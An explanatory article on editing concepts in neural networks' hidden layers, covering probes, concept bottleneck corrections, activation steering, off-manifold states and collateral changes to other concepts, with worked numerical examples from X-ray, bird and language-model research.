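# Concept edits in hidden layers: off-manifold activations and collateral damage

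## What is a concept edit in a hidden layer, and how can it go wrong?

A neural network turns an input into an answer through a chain of layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, which the next layer takes as its input. For a given input, the list at a chosen layer is the network's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. No one assigns meanings to these numbers in advance, but after training they often carry information about concepts, which are properties people have names for, such as whether a bird has black wings, a lung holds fluid, or a sentence is polite. A concept edit is a deliberate change to the hidden state, made while the network runs and intended to give one or more concepts a chosen value. The remaining layers then compute the answer from the changed numbers.

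A doctor may edit a hidden layer to correct a finding that an X-ray classifier missed and see how the classifier's answer changes. An engineer may do so to make a language model write in a warmer tone without retraining it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, edit hidden states to test what those states encode. This last use assumes that the edited states are realistic ones for the network. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call this assumption fundamental but often untested.

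### Hidden states, concepts and probes

We can split the network at the layer of interest into h, everything up to and including that layer, and g, everything after it. An input x gives the hidden state z = h(x), and the answer is g(z). This notation comes from *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024), whose chest X-ray classifier is the running example here. Its input x is a 224 by 224 pixel radiograph, and its answer is whether the image contains any finding. The part h consists of a ResNet-18, which is a standard image network, and the first two of the four layers stacked on top of it.

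The concepts in this example are 13 yes-or-no labels, including edema (fluid in the lungs), fracture, lung opacity, pneumonia and support devices. A labelling program extracted them from radiologists' written reports. The classifier was trained only on images and answers, so no number in z was designed to represent edema.

To read edema out of z, we need a concept probe, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines as a classifier trained to predict a concept from another model's hidden representation. We collect hidden states for inputs with known concept labels, then fit a small model to predict the labels from the states. The simplest is a linear probe, which has a weight vector w and an offset b for each concept, computes w·z + b, and maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and moving z along it raises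 the probe's output.

A good probe reading doesn't guarantee that an edit changes the intended concept, because probes detect correlations, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* warns. A probe for edema may be accurate because it detects something correlated with edema. Suppose most edema patients in the data were too ill to stand and had their X-rays taken lying down. A probe could then predict edema quite well from traces of posture, and an edit that raised the "edema" reading might mostly alter posture. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) similarly noted in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that even when some combination of neurons predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to modify the activations so that only that concept changes.

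### Editing a state to match a correction

Laguna and colleagues give a method for editing concepts in a hidden layer that works on any trained network with a suitable layer. If the concepts are related to the classifier's answer in nonlinear ways that a doctor doesn't know, it is more useful for the doctor to supply the finding and let the network recompute than to overrule the final answer.

To make a concept edit, one first fits a probe q on a small set of examples with concept labels, then finds an edited state z′ at which the probe's outputs are close to the desired values. Feeding z′ to g gives the new answer.

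The middle step does the real work. Write c′ for the full list of wanted concept values. If the doctor corrects only edema, c′ contains the corrected value for edema and, for the other 12 concepts, the values that the probe had already predicted. The ideal edit would be the state nearest to z at which the probe reads exactly c′. Laguna and colleagues solve a softer version and choose z′ to minimise

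λ · L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

Here L is the probe loss, which grows as the probe's readings move away from the target values, and d is the distance between the old state and the new one. The main experiments use Euclidean distance for d. The search starts at z and takes small downhill steps until the state stops changing or it reaches the step limit.

The positive number λ sets how heavily disagreement with the doctor counts relative to the distance the hidden state moves. For example, suppose the hidden state z is a single number, starting at −1, and the probe's reading is σ(2z), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reading starts at 0.12 and the doctor wants 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the reading, and the distance is squared to keep the arithmetic easy. With λ = 0.8, the best edit moves the state by 0.56 and raises the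 reading only to 0.29, so the probe still classifies the concept as absent. With λ = 8, the edit moves the state by 1.67 and the reading reaches 0.79. No finite λ brings it all the way to 1. λ has no universal scale, because its effect depends on the size of the probe's weights. Laguna and colleagues used 0.8 as an average case, without tuning, and note that larger values can move edited states away from where most normal states lie.

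Most of the trouble comes from two omissions in this objective. First, the distance term compares z′ only with this patient's own z, not with the other states the network produces, so a small edit can still result in a state unlike any of them. Second, the probe term preserves other concepts only if they are among the 13 with labels, and only to the extent that the probe predicts them correctly. Only the distance term limits changes to unlabelled properties, such as the patient's age or the make of the scanner. Laguna and colleagues also warn that the edited states and new answers are likely to be spurious if the activations do not correlate with the concepts or the probe cannot predict the concepts accurately.

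### Bottleneck corrections and steering

A concept bottleneck model avoids the search. Koh and colleagues build a network that first predicts a set of named concepts and then computes its answer only from those predictions. In their knee X-ray model, the bottleneck has ten entries for clinical features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the answer is a grade for the severity of arthritis. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she overwrites that entry, and the second half of the model recomputes the grade with the other nine entries unchanged. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes the same operation for skin images. When the detector for "dots" fires on unmarked skin, the user sets its output to zero.

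In a bottleneck, it is clear which entry to change for a given concept, but the edited values may still be unrealistic. Some bottlenecks hold raw scores instead of probabilities, so "yes" has no obvious numerical value. For those, Koh and colleagues set the score to its 5th percentile over the training data if the concept is absent and its 95th if it is present, a choice they call ad hoc. They also point out that a predictor trained on predicted concepts may receive inputs from a different distribution once true values replace them.

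Steering is cruder than either method, and it is the usual one for language models. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes it as adding vectors to a model's computations (its forward passes) while its weights stay fixed. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the edit as adding m·v to a hidden state, where v is a fixed direction and m sets the strength. A common way to get v is to run the model on two sets of prompts, one that brings out the wanted behaviour and one that does not, and subtract the average hidden state of the second set from that of the first. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the properties for which researchers have found such directions.

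Basic steering adds the same vector to every state, whether or not the sentence was already cheerful. It has no target value for the individual input, and the operator picks m by trial and error. Laguna's edit, by contrast, can be large for one patient and almost nothing for another whose readings already agree with the doctor.

### What counts as an abnormal state

Judging whether an edited hidden state is unusual requires comparing it with the activation distribution, which is the distribution of hidden states that the unedited network produces on ordinary inputs. Researchers estimate this distribution from recorded examples. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, for instance, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) fitted a generative model to one billion activations that a language model produced on web text.

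A common hypothesis is that ordinary hidden states lie near a manifold, a surface of much lower dimension than the space around it, like a crumpled sheet of paper in a room. Xu and colleagues explicitly assume that there is some low-dimensional set M such that, for inputs the model handles stably, the hidden state lies within a small distance ε of M with probability at least 1 − δ. They do not specify the shape of M. A state far from M is "off-manifold".

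For judging edits, off-manifold has to be a matter of degree, based on how rarely, if ever, the activation distribution reaches the region where the edited state lies. If the term covered every state that no prompt produces exactly, it would apply to nearly every edit. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under fairly mild assumptions, a steered state almost surely matches no state that any prompt produces. Prompts are strings of discrete tokens, so they can be listed, and the states they lead to are isolated points in a continuous space. Even a nudge far too small to change a single output word would normally land between those points.

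### Three failures that come apart

An edit can fail by producing an unrealistic state z′. One can check for this by comparing z′ with the activation distribution, whatever the edit was for.

An edit can also change concepts that nobody meant to change, which shows up when z′ is compared with the original z. For language models, *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines collateral damage as the squared shift the edit causes along a direction f that stands for some other feature, averaged over all such directions. It is safer to call any shift that should not follow from the edit collateral change, and to call it damage only where it does harm. Shifts that should follow from the edit are intended propagation. Side effects can also be asymmetric. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), which maps how steering each of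 67 behaviours affects the others, describes cases where steering A amplifies B while steering B suppresses A.

An edit may also make the network worse at its task. Xu and colleagues give the example of a model steered towards positive sentiment and told to review a restaurant. It might produce a string like "food food wonderful ???", which is positive but isn't a review. They therefore score the pull towards the concept ("preference") separately from the ability to produce a coherent, relevant text ("utility"). *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides the losses more finely, into language quality, task capabilities, and safety and reliability, again separately from whether the target concept appears.

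This last failure, the loss of utility, needs a definition separate from the others, though the literature sometimes merges them. Xu and colleagues assume that utility falls mainly because states leave the manifold, while Nguyen and colleagues trace the loss to shifts along other features. Either explanation may be right for a given network, but experiments can't test them if the definitions already assume one of them.

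Realism and locality are different properties. A blunt way to give a patient's hidden state the value "edema present" is to replace it with the hidden state of another patient who has edema. The new state is realistic because the network produced it from a real radiograph, but the swap also replaces all the other information about the first patient.

A subtler case comes from image generation. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, worked with networks that turn a vector of random numbers into a photorealistic face. They fitted a linear classifier to separate vectors that give faces with eyeglasses from vectors that give faces without, then moved a vector across the boundary. The face gains glasses and still looks like a photograph. But older people wear glasses more often, the two attributes are coupled in the network, and a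 push towards glasses can age the face too. (The vector here is the generator's input and not a middle layer, but the operation is the same.)

An edit that changes only one coordinate can still produce a state that never occurs normally. Grant and colleagues imagine that all normal states of some class lie inside a disc of radius r. One state sits at the right edge, at (r, 0) measured from the centre, and another at the top edge, at (0, r). Copying the first coordinate of the right-hand state into the top one gives (r, r). Each coordinate has a value that occurs in normal states, but the combination never does, because it lies about 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc.

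Chest X-rays provide an example of such a combination. Edema appears as increased opacity, according to *RadEdit* (2023), and *VinDr-CXR* (2020), a collection of annotated chest X-rays, defines "lung opacity" as a blanket tag for any abnormal opacity in the lung fields. Suppose the probe predicts that both edema and lung opacity are absent, and the doctor corrects only edema. Laguna's procedure then keeps "lung opacity: absent" as a target and searches for a state with edema but no visible opacity. This pairing makes little sense on an image, but it may well occur in the labels, because a radiologist who has written "edema" has little reason to add "opacity". A probe trained on those labels would learn the same pattern.

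Luo and colleagues pull a strange edited state back towards normal ones by adding noise to it and letting their generative model remove the noise. Adding more noise lets the model correct the state more, but less of the original signal survives.

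## Which changes in other concepts should follow an edit?

Whether a change in a second concept counts as damage depends on the purpose of the edit. If a doctor corrects the reading for "edema" and the reading for "lung opacity" rises with it, she may want that rise. The same rise would spoil an experiment on how much the classifier relies on edema alone. "Set concept A to this value" can mean at least three things, which differ in what should happen to the other concepts.

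### Three readings of one instruction

On the surgical reading, an edit sets A to its new value and leaves all other concepts unchanged. Corrections in an ordinary concept bottleneck work this way, and so does Laguna's edit for the labelled concepts.

On the causal reading, editing A changes its effects but not its causes. Researchers in causal inference write this operation as do(A = a) and draw the concepts as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. As *Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs* (2020) explains, do(A = a) replaces the rule that normally produces A with the constant a, which removes every arrow pointing at A. The arrows out of A remain, so the change can affect only concepts downstream of A.

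On the evidence reading, by contrast, A had the value a all along, and we have just found out. Our estimates should therefore change for every concept correlated with A, including its causes.

Suppose a photograph shows a duck on a pond with its feet under water. The classifier predicts no webbed feet, and a birdwatcher corrects it. A surgical edit leaves the bill, the plumage and the background at their predicted values. A causal edit does nearly the same, because webbed feet don't cause a flat bill; at most, it would raise a concept such as "swims well". On the evidence reading, the correction changes many more concepts. Birds with webbed feet tend to be ducks, geese and gulls, so a flat bill becomes more likely and a hooked one less likely. If the bill is in plain view, these probabilities change little, because the image already shows its shape.

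The causal and surgical readings give different results for edema. The surgical edit leaves the odd pairing of edema with no lung opacity. On the causal reading, predicted opacity rises because the fluid causes it, but predicted heart size stays the same because the heart is upstream of the edema. On the evidence reading, an enlarged heart also becomes more likely, because heart failure often causes edema and often comes with an enlarged heart. Support devices become more likely too, because patients with edema are often ill enough to need tubes and lines.

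The evidence reading best suits a doctor who corrects a missed finding, such as fluid in the lungs, because she is reporting that it was there when the image was taken. The causal reading suits questions about change, such as what the image would look like if treatment cleared the edema. The surgical reading suits a researcher who wants to isolate the network's use of one concept, or a doctor who has checked all 13 findings and disagrees with only one. An engineer who steers a language model towards politeness isn't reporting anything about the prompt, and would usually want the facts in the answer to stay the same, regardless of what accompanied politeness in the training text.

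The literature doesn't always separate these purposes. Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, motivate a causal model by noting that knowing a patient smokes should raise the likelihood of lung cancer. But learning that a patient has lung cancer also makes it more likely that the patient smokes, and a strictly causal edit would ignore that. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, are more explicit that they use their model to correct mistaken predictions, not to speculate about counterfactuals, because it does not capture causal relationships.

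### The readings in numbers

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, and a probe reads concept A from the first and concept B from the second. Over ordinary inputs, each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The current state is (0, 0), and we set A to 2.

The surgical edit gives (2, 0). For the evidence reading we need the value of B to expect when A is 2. If the two coordinates follow a joint normal distribution, that value is

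mean of B + (covariance of A and B ÷ variance of A) × (new A − mean of A) = 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

so the edit gives (2, 1.8). This moves the state further than the surgical edit does, yet leaves it much closer to the ordinary states.

The correlation doesn't determine how editing A changes B. If A causes B and nothing else connects them, B rises to 1.8. If B causes A, or a third factor causes both, B stays at 0. All of these arrangements can produce a correlation of 0.9, so no amount of data on A and B alone can distinguish them.

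Intended propagation is the movement in B that the chosen reading requires, and collateral change is any departure from that movement. If an edit lands on (2, 1), B has moved 1 too far on the surgical reading but 0.8 too little on the evidence reading, under which leaving B at 0 would be even worse. Anyone who uses a selectivity score that penalises every movement in B is therefore assuming the surgical reading, perhaps unintentionally.

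### Models that pass corrections on

Several research groups have built bottlenecks that deliberately update the other concepts when one is edited. These models work on named concept predictions rather than an arbitrary hidden layer, but the updated values could also serve as targets in Laguna's search.

Havasi and colleagues use an autoregressive design, in which a small network predicts each concept from the image and all the concepts before it in the list. If "webbed feet" comes tenth and the birdwatcher corrects it, the networks for the eleventh concept onwards receive the corrected value as input. To update the first nine, the model draws many complete lists of concept values (200 in the experiments), all with the corrected entry fixed. It weights each list by the probability it would have given to webbed feet based on that list's first nine values, so lists with a flat bill count for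 more than lists with a hooked bill. The final prediction is the weighted average across the lists.

They tested this on a standard collection of bird photographs with 200 species and 112 concepts. Before any corrections, the sequential model got all 112 concepts right for 81.4% of images, against 68.0% for a comparable model that predicted them independently. It also made the best use of corrections among the models they compared. However, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) found in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* that it took 15 times as long as an ordinary bottleneck to process the test images.

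Vandenhirtz and colleagues replace the sequence with a covariance matrix. Their example is a yellow warbler: if a user reports that the bird's main colour is yellow, a yellow crown should become likelier too. For each image the network outputs an average raw score for every concept and a matrix Σ describing how the scores vary together. When the user corrects a set of concepts S, the model gives them new scores and shifts the average scores of the rest by

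Σ(rest, S) × Σ(S, S)⁻¹ × (new scores of S − old average scores of S)

With one corrected concept and the numbers above, this is 0.9 × 1 × 2 = 1.8. The correction also makes the prediction of B more certain, reducing its variance from 1 to 0.19. The model then draws yes-or-no values for the uncorrected concepts and predicts the answer from the full list of concept values.

Choosing the new score for a corrected concept takes care, because an error in it also affects the scores of correlated concepts. Koh's percentile rule can give a concept that is present a lower score than the model predicted, and the formula then shifts every correlated concept in the wrong direction. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead search within a 99% confidence region around the prediction for the scores that best fit the user's values, and they let each score move only towards the correction.

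The matrix can vary by image or be the same for all of them. A per-image matrix can reflect what the image shows, so the prediction for a clearly visible bill need not change much when the user corrects the feet. A shared matrix can't adapt this way, but people can inspect it as a single map of which concepts go together. The per-image version responded better to corrections on natural images, while the shared one was slightly better on synthetic data built with fixed correlations. Both improved faster than the alternatives over the first few corrections and ran about as fast as an ordinary bottleneck.

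Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, add the matrix to a bottleneck that someone has already trained. They freeze the old model and train only the part that supplies the covariances. To compare models, they plot accuracy against the number of corrected concepts, starting with the concepts the model is least sure of, and measure the area under the curve on a scale from 0 to 1. On the bird photographs, with one shared matrix, they found:

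| Model | Species accuracy before corrections | Area under the correction curve | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 67.4% | 0.955 | 7,204 s |
| Stochastic bottleneck, trained from scratch | 65.5% | 0.967 | 8,134 s |
| Matrix added afterwards | 68.4% | 0.968 | 740 s |
| Matrix added afterwards, trained on simulated corrections | 68.2% | 0.970 | 14,084 s |

The added matrix gives most of the benefit for about a tenth of the training time of the original model. The areas don't show, however, that the model trained from scratch improved faster than the one with the added matrix over the first few corrections, which are the ones a busy user is likely to make. The order of corrections also matters. When Hoffmann and colleagues corrected concepts at random, the version trained on simulated corrections scored 0.885, below the ordinary bottleneck's 0.893.

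A covariance matrix can represent only linear relations between scores. In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) use a small neural network to learn the relations instead. The network takes the full list of concept values, including the user's corrections, and outputs a revised list. The model then restores the user's corrections in case the network changed them. They train the network by simulating a user who corrects one concept after another and comparing the revised list with the true labels at each step.

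On the bird photographs, where one correction covers a group of related concepts, the model needed 11 corrections to cut the concept error tenfold with the revision step and 23 without it. On a collection of animal photographs with 85 attributes, it needed about 16 instead of more than 60. The gain in final answers was smaller, with 98% accuracy on the animals taking 12 corrections instead of 19. Part of the improvement comes from better choices of which concept the user should check next, since the revised values also determine that order. Singhi and colleagues found much smaller gains when they chose the order from the original predictions.

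The bird results probably make propagation look more effective than it would be on other data. Researchers who use this collection usually give all birds of a species the same concept labels, by majority vote, so every raven is labeled as having black wings even if a particular photograph suggests otherwise. A few correct concepts therefore nearly identify the species, which determines all the other concepts. Two patients with edema can differ in every other finding, so correcting one concept for an X-ray should be less useful for predicting the others.

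### Following causes and categories

The models above treat an edit as evidence about the other concepts. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) instead treats it as a causal intervention. Its model predicts each concept from its direct causes in a causal graph, using weights that a network computes from the image, so correcting a concept changes only its descendants. To build the graph, an algorithm looks for dependencies in the data, and a language model with access to background documents decides the direction of uncertain links or discards them.

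Chen and Zhao also start from a causal graph, but they combine its predictions with those of an image network. The network's predictions are based on the image and don't account for the correction's effect on other concepts. The graph's predictions include that effect but don't use the image. For each combination of concept values, the model raises the network's probability to the power 1 − α and the graph's to the power α, multiplies the two, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With α = 0, the model uses only the network's predictions for the other concepts, so the edit is surgical.

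The best α depends on how accurately the network predicts concepts from the image. On ordinary test images, accuracy peaked at α = 0.3. When Chen and Zhao turned the images upside down, the network's concept accuracy fell sharply, and accuracy after corrections rose steadily with α. On these upside-down images, their model beat the next best by about 23 points on pairs of handwritten digits after one correction, and by about 24 points on celebrity faces after two. On ordinary images, the models they compared performed similarly on most datasets. Propagation helps most where the original predictions are worst, as we would expect under the evidence reading.

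We can learn little from these experiments about whether the causal reading is better than the evidence reading for corrections, because both groups corrected concepts from the top of the graph down, causes before effects. If no hidden factor links the concepts, finding out the value of a concept at the top has the same consequences for the concepts below as setting it by force. The readings differ when a user corrects an effect but not its cause, as when a doctor corrects edema before anyone has looked at the heart.

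Other designs give the user more control. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a graph-based model with two kinds of correction: a standard one, which changes only the final answer, and a propagating one, which also changes other concepts. The paper treats the graph's arrows as causal only by analogy. In *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025), corrections pass from parent concepts to their children and further descendants.

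Some links between concepts hold by definition, whatever the training data look like. For example, a dog is an animal. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) uses such links by placing concepts in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches in a tree grows with depth. Each concept has a cone, wide for general concepts and narrow for specific ones, and the cone for "animal" should contain the point for "dog". When a user switches "animal" off, the model also switches off every concept inside its cone. The model applies the cone's boundary more or less strictly depending on how specific the parent concept is, using a rule fitted to 10,000 pairs from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

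When a simulated user switched off concepts that were absent from the image but had contributed to a wrong answer, this model corrected 19% more mistakes than a bottleneck model in flat space. The two models also detect concepts differently, so propagation may not explain the whole gap. Giving the flat model WordNet's hierarchy made no measurable difference, but the test was weak because WordNet contained only 101 of the 613 concepts for one image collection, and none of the concepts that mattered most had valid children in it. The approach suits concepts such as "lung opacity" and "edema" better than bird features such as "spotted wing", which isn't a kind of anything else on the list. Uyterlinde and colleagues note this poor fit.

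### Copied correlations

De Felice and colleagues object that bottlenecks that learn associations between concepts will also learn spurious ones. A model trained in an intensive care unit may learn that edema and support devices go together. In an outpatient clinic, correcting "edema" would then raise "support devices" for patients who have none. A surgical edit can't cause this error because it changes only "edema". Propagating a correct edit can therefore introduce several errors, which the user may miss because she checked only the concept she changed.

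One reply is that a correlation can be good evidence without being causal. A falling barometer doesn't cause rain, but it is still a reason to take an umbrella. As long as new patients resemble those in the training data, raising "support devices" will improve the estimate on average. This answers the objection for a model used where it was trained, but not once the population changes.

De Felice and colleagues use a causal graph to determine which changes should follow an edit, and they tested this approach on coloured digits. All odd digits were green in training, but all even digits were green at test time. Every model misread the new images because it had learned to use colour as a shortcut. After the researchers supplied the correct number, the causal model identified odd and even digits with about 90% accuracy, the largest improvement of any model tested. The search for dependencies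 in the data had linked colour to parity, but the language model removed that link, so the protection against the shortcut came from knowledge outside the data.

In a second test, on unfair influence, De Felice and colleagues invented a hiring rule for labelled photographs of faces. Under this rule, attractiveness affected the decision only through a concept called "qualified". Fixing "qualified" reduced the effect of attractiveness to zero in the causal model, but an effect of 14.8% remained in the stochastic bottleneck, because all its concepts feed directly into the answer. The causal reading therefore has a clear advantage for blocking an influence, although in this test the experimenters had designed the path they blocked.

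Real graphs are harder to get right. On a benchmark network of biological signals with 17 true links, De Felice and colleagues' procedure made 7 errors, down from 17 before they consulted the language model. On a weather network with 66 links, it made 22 errors, and the language model did not help. Chen and Zhao assume that the graph is known and that no hidden factor influences two of its concepts. Hospital data would often violate the second assumption, since illness severity affects many findings and may not be labeled.

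Users can also inspect and limit what a model propagates. Vandenhirtz and colleagues note that users could edit individual entries of the covariance matrix, but leave this for future work. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* lets an expert, during training, forbid one concept from being another's parent. Users can switch off Hoffmann and colleagues' add-on, which restores the original bottleneck's predictions exactly. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest this for medical settings, where a regulator may have approved only the original model.

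## Why does moving along a probe's direction disturb other concepts?

An edit can change concepts other than the ones it targets. With a linear probe for a single concept, Laguna's search moves the hidden state along the probe's weight vector w, because that direction raises the probe's reading most per unit of distance. Steering also moves states along a fixed direction, which may come from a probe or from a difference between averages. At least five mechanisms can cause such a move to change something else or take the state outside the normal range.

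### Reading a concept versus writing it

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, x1 = a + n and x2 = n, where a is the concept we want to edit and n is unrelated to it. In an X-ray classifier, a might be edema and n might be exposure brightness. The best linear probe for a has weights (1, −1), because x1 − x2 equals a. The probe weights x2 as heavily as x1, even though x2 does not depend on a.

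The smallest edit that raises this probe's reading by 2 is (+1, −1). It raises a by 2, but it also lowers n by 1, because x2 is n. The edit (+2, 0) also raises the reading by 2 and changes only a. But it is 1.4 times as long, so a search that penalises distance will select (+1, −1) instead.

The example comes from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, where the coordinates are brain sensors and n might be a heartbeat. They call (1, −1) a filter and (1, 0) a pattern. The filter is the direction used to read a, and the pattern is the direction in which the coordinates move when a changes. A filter has to amplify the signal and cancel interference, and the cancelling makes its direction differ from the pattern's. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) makes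 the same distinction for image networks, calling the filter a "decoding" direction and the pattern an "encoding" direction.

Haufe and colleagues also give a formula for getting the pattern from the filter:

pattern = (covariance matrix of the hidden states × w) ÷ variance of the reading

If a and n are independent and each has variance 1, the covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives the expected (1, 0). For a yes-or-no concept, the pattern is the covariance of the states with the labels, and it points from the average state without the concept to the average state with it. This mean difference is also the most common steering vector.

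Moving along a filter can produce unrealistic states as well as collateral change. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, states with the concept centre on (1.5, 0) and states without it on (−1.5, 0). The groups differ only in x1, but the noise in x1 and x2 is correlated, and the best probe has weights in the ratio 1 to 2. The shortest edit that gives the average "absent" state the same probe reading as the average "present" state is (+0.6, +1.2). It leaves x2 about three standard deviations above its mean, although x2 is unrelated to the concept. The edit along the pattern, (+3, 0), is more than twice as long but lands in the middle of the "present" states. Probes tend to rely on combinations of coordinates that vary little within each group, so even a short move along them is a large departure from normal.

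Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, checked this in image classifiers by adding artificial concepts to images, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. The change in a network's hidden states when the timestamp is added to an image gives the true writing direction. At all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on three image collections, the mean difference was closer to this direction than the probe's weights were, but the probe was better at distinguishing images with the concept from images without it.

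They then fine-tuned three networks to stop responding to the timestamp, representing it with either the mean difference or a probe's direction. In one network, the share of the prediction attributed to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the mean difference, but only to 54% with the best probe. In the other two, that share barely fell with either direction, but the mean difference improved accuracy on timestamped images more than the probes did. In one of these, a ResNet-18, accuracy on timestamped images rose from 54% to 73% with the mean difference and to 60% with the best probe, though the mean difference also lowered accuracy on images without the timestamp from 84% to 76%. In the other, the mean difference raised accuracy on timestamped images from 55% to 61%, while none of the probes helped.

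For language models, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole series of directions between a probe and the mean difference Δμ:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ × Δμ

Here Σ describes how the states vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for this variation, as a good probe does, while a very large λ leaves only Δμ. For a fair comparison, the edit strength for each direction was set so that every edit disturbed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

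Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models from different developers. The best probes scored a random example with the concept above one without it 96–98% of the time, against 60–89% for the mean difference. But steering with the best truthfulness probe shifted the models towards true answers only 21–64% as much as steering with the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two did better still, by 27–56%. Most of this advantage seems to come from using different kinds of text for probing and steering, because it shrank or disappeared when the texts were matched. Their measure of disturbance doesn't identify which other concepts moved, but it shows that a good probe can be an inefficient direction for changing its own concept.

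Moving along the mean difference can also change other concepts. If a and n have a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives the pattern (1.5, 0.5), which raises n by 0.5 for every unit of a. This rise in n is correct on the evidence reading but collateral on the surgical reading.

### Probes that use correlated concepts

In the first example, the probe used n to cancel interference. A probe may also use a concept because it correlates with the target. For example, an edema probe may rely partly on the patient's posture. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the target's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

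A probe can give weight to features other than its target concept because doing so can widen its margin, the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training example. When a boundary can separate the examples perfectly, a probe trained for long enough with the usual logistic loss approaches the boundary with the widest margin. Suppose coordinate p encodes the target concept and m encodes something else. Most examples with the concept have p = 1 and m = 1, while a few have p = 3 and m = −1. Examples without the concept have the same values with the signs reversed. A probe that uses only p classifies every example correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that weights p and m equally also classifies every example correctly, but its margin is 1.41, the widest possible. Training therefore leads to the mixed probe, and an edit along its weights changes m as much as p.

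Kumar and colleagues tested the consequences for concept removal, a method that trains a probe, deletes the component of every hidden state along the probe's weights, and repeats this with new probes. They began with classifiers trained on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the concept could not help them predict the labels. Removing the concept correctly should have left the classifiers' accuracy unchanged.

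In one task, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words such as "never" and "nobody", which are common in contradictions. Removing the concept reduced this classifier to guessing whenever the concept and the answer were correlated in the probes' training data. On two collections of tweets, where the concept was the author's gender or race, accuracy fell below 60% when the concept and the answer were correlated in this way.

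These collapses overstate the danger of a single edit, because each round deletes another direction and enough rounds can erase everything. The damage after a few rounds is more relevant. In a test with artificial sentences, a classifier had to detect number words, and the concept to be removed was sentence length, which agreed with the correct answer 80% of the time. After about seven rounds, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%, more than before any removal. Trying to remove length had made the classifier depend on it more, because the probe's direction mixed length with the features the classifier used.

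For a moderate edit, this mechanism mainly causes collateral change rather than off-manifold activations. Since p and m usually rise together, raising both gives a combination that the network often produces. On the evidence reading, some movement in m is correct. But the examples nearest the boundary determine how much m moves, and they may not reflect the overall correlation, so m would move by the right amount only by chance.

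### More concepts than dimensions

Even an edit along a concept's exact writing direction can disturb other concepts, because the network may not have a separate direction for each one. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual explanation, superposition. A language model has to represent far more features than its hidden state has dimensions, so it stores them along overlapping directions. This causes little interference in normal use because most features are absent from any one input.

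Let u be the direction for politeness and v the direction for formality, both of length 1, with a cosine of 0.3 between them (perpendicular directions have a cosine of 0). Adding 2u to a hidden state raises the reading along u by 2 and the reading along v by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. A later layer that reads along v gets the same value as if the edit had added 0.6v, even though it added only the politeness direction. The edited state may still be realistic, since a polite prompt could have produced the same increase along v.

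We can keep the reading along v unchanged by moving along u − 0.3v, which is perpendicular to v. Raising the reading along u by 2 then takes an edit of about 2.2u − 0.66v. This edit is only 5% longer than the original, but it subtracts formality. If the network normally represents formality only in amounts of zero or more, and the prompt contained none, the edited state has a negative amount, which no ordinary input would produce. The correction would then avoid the collateral change but make the state less realistic.

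When a network stores many concepts, moving along one concept's direction inevitably shifts the readings of some others. In a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so an edit of length 2 shifts the reading of an unrelated concept by only about 0.04. But if the network stores 20,480 concepts, the squares of these shifts add up to about 40, ten times the square of the intended shift. The effect on the network's answer depends on the later layers. A layer that responds only to readings above a threshold would filter out most of the shifts, though a strong enough edit could push some past the threshold. Related concepts, such as politeness and formality, are also likely to overlap more than random directions do.

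There is less evidence on how much this matters in real models. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that one prominent comparison of steering methods scores fluency, instruction following and the presence of the target concept, but doesn't explicitly test for effects on other concepts.

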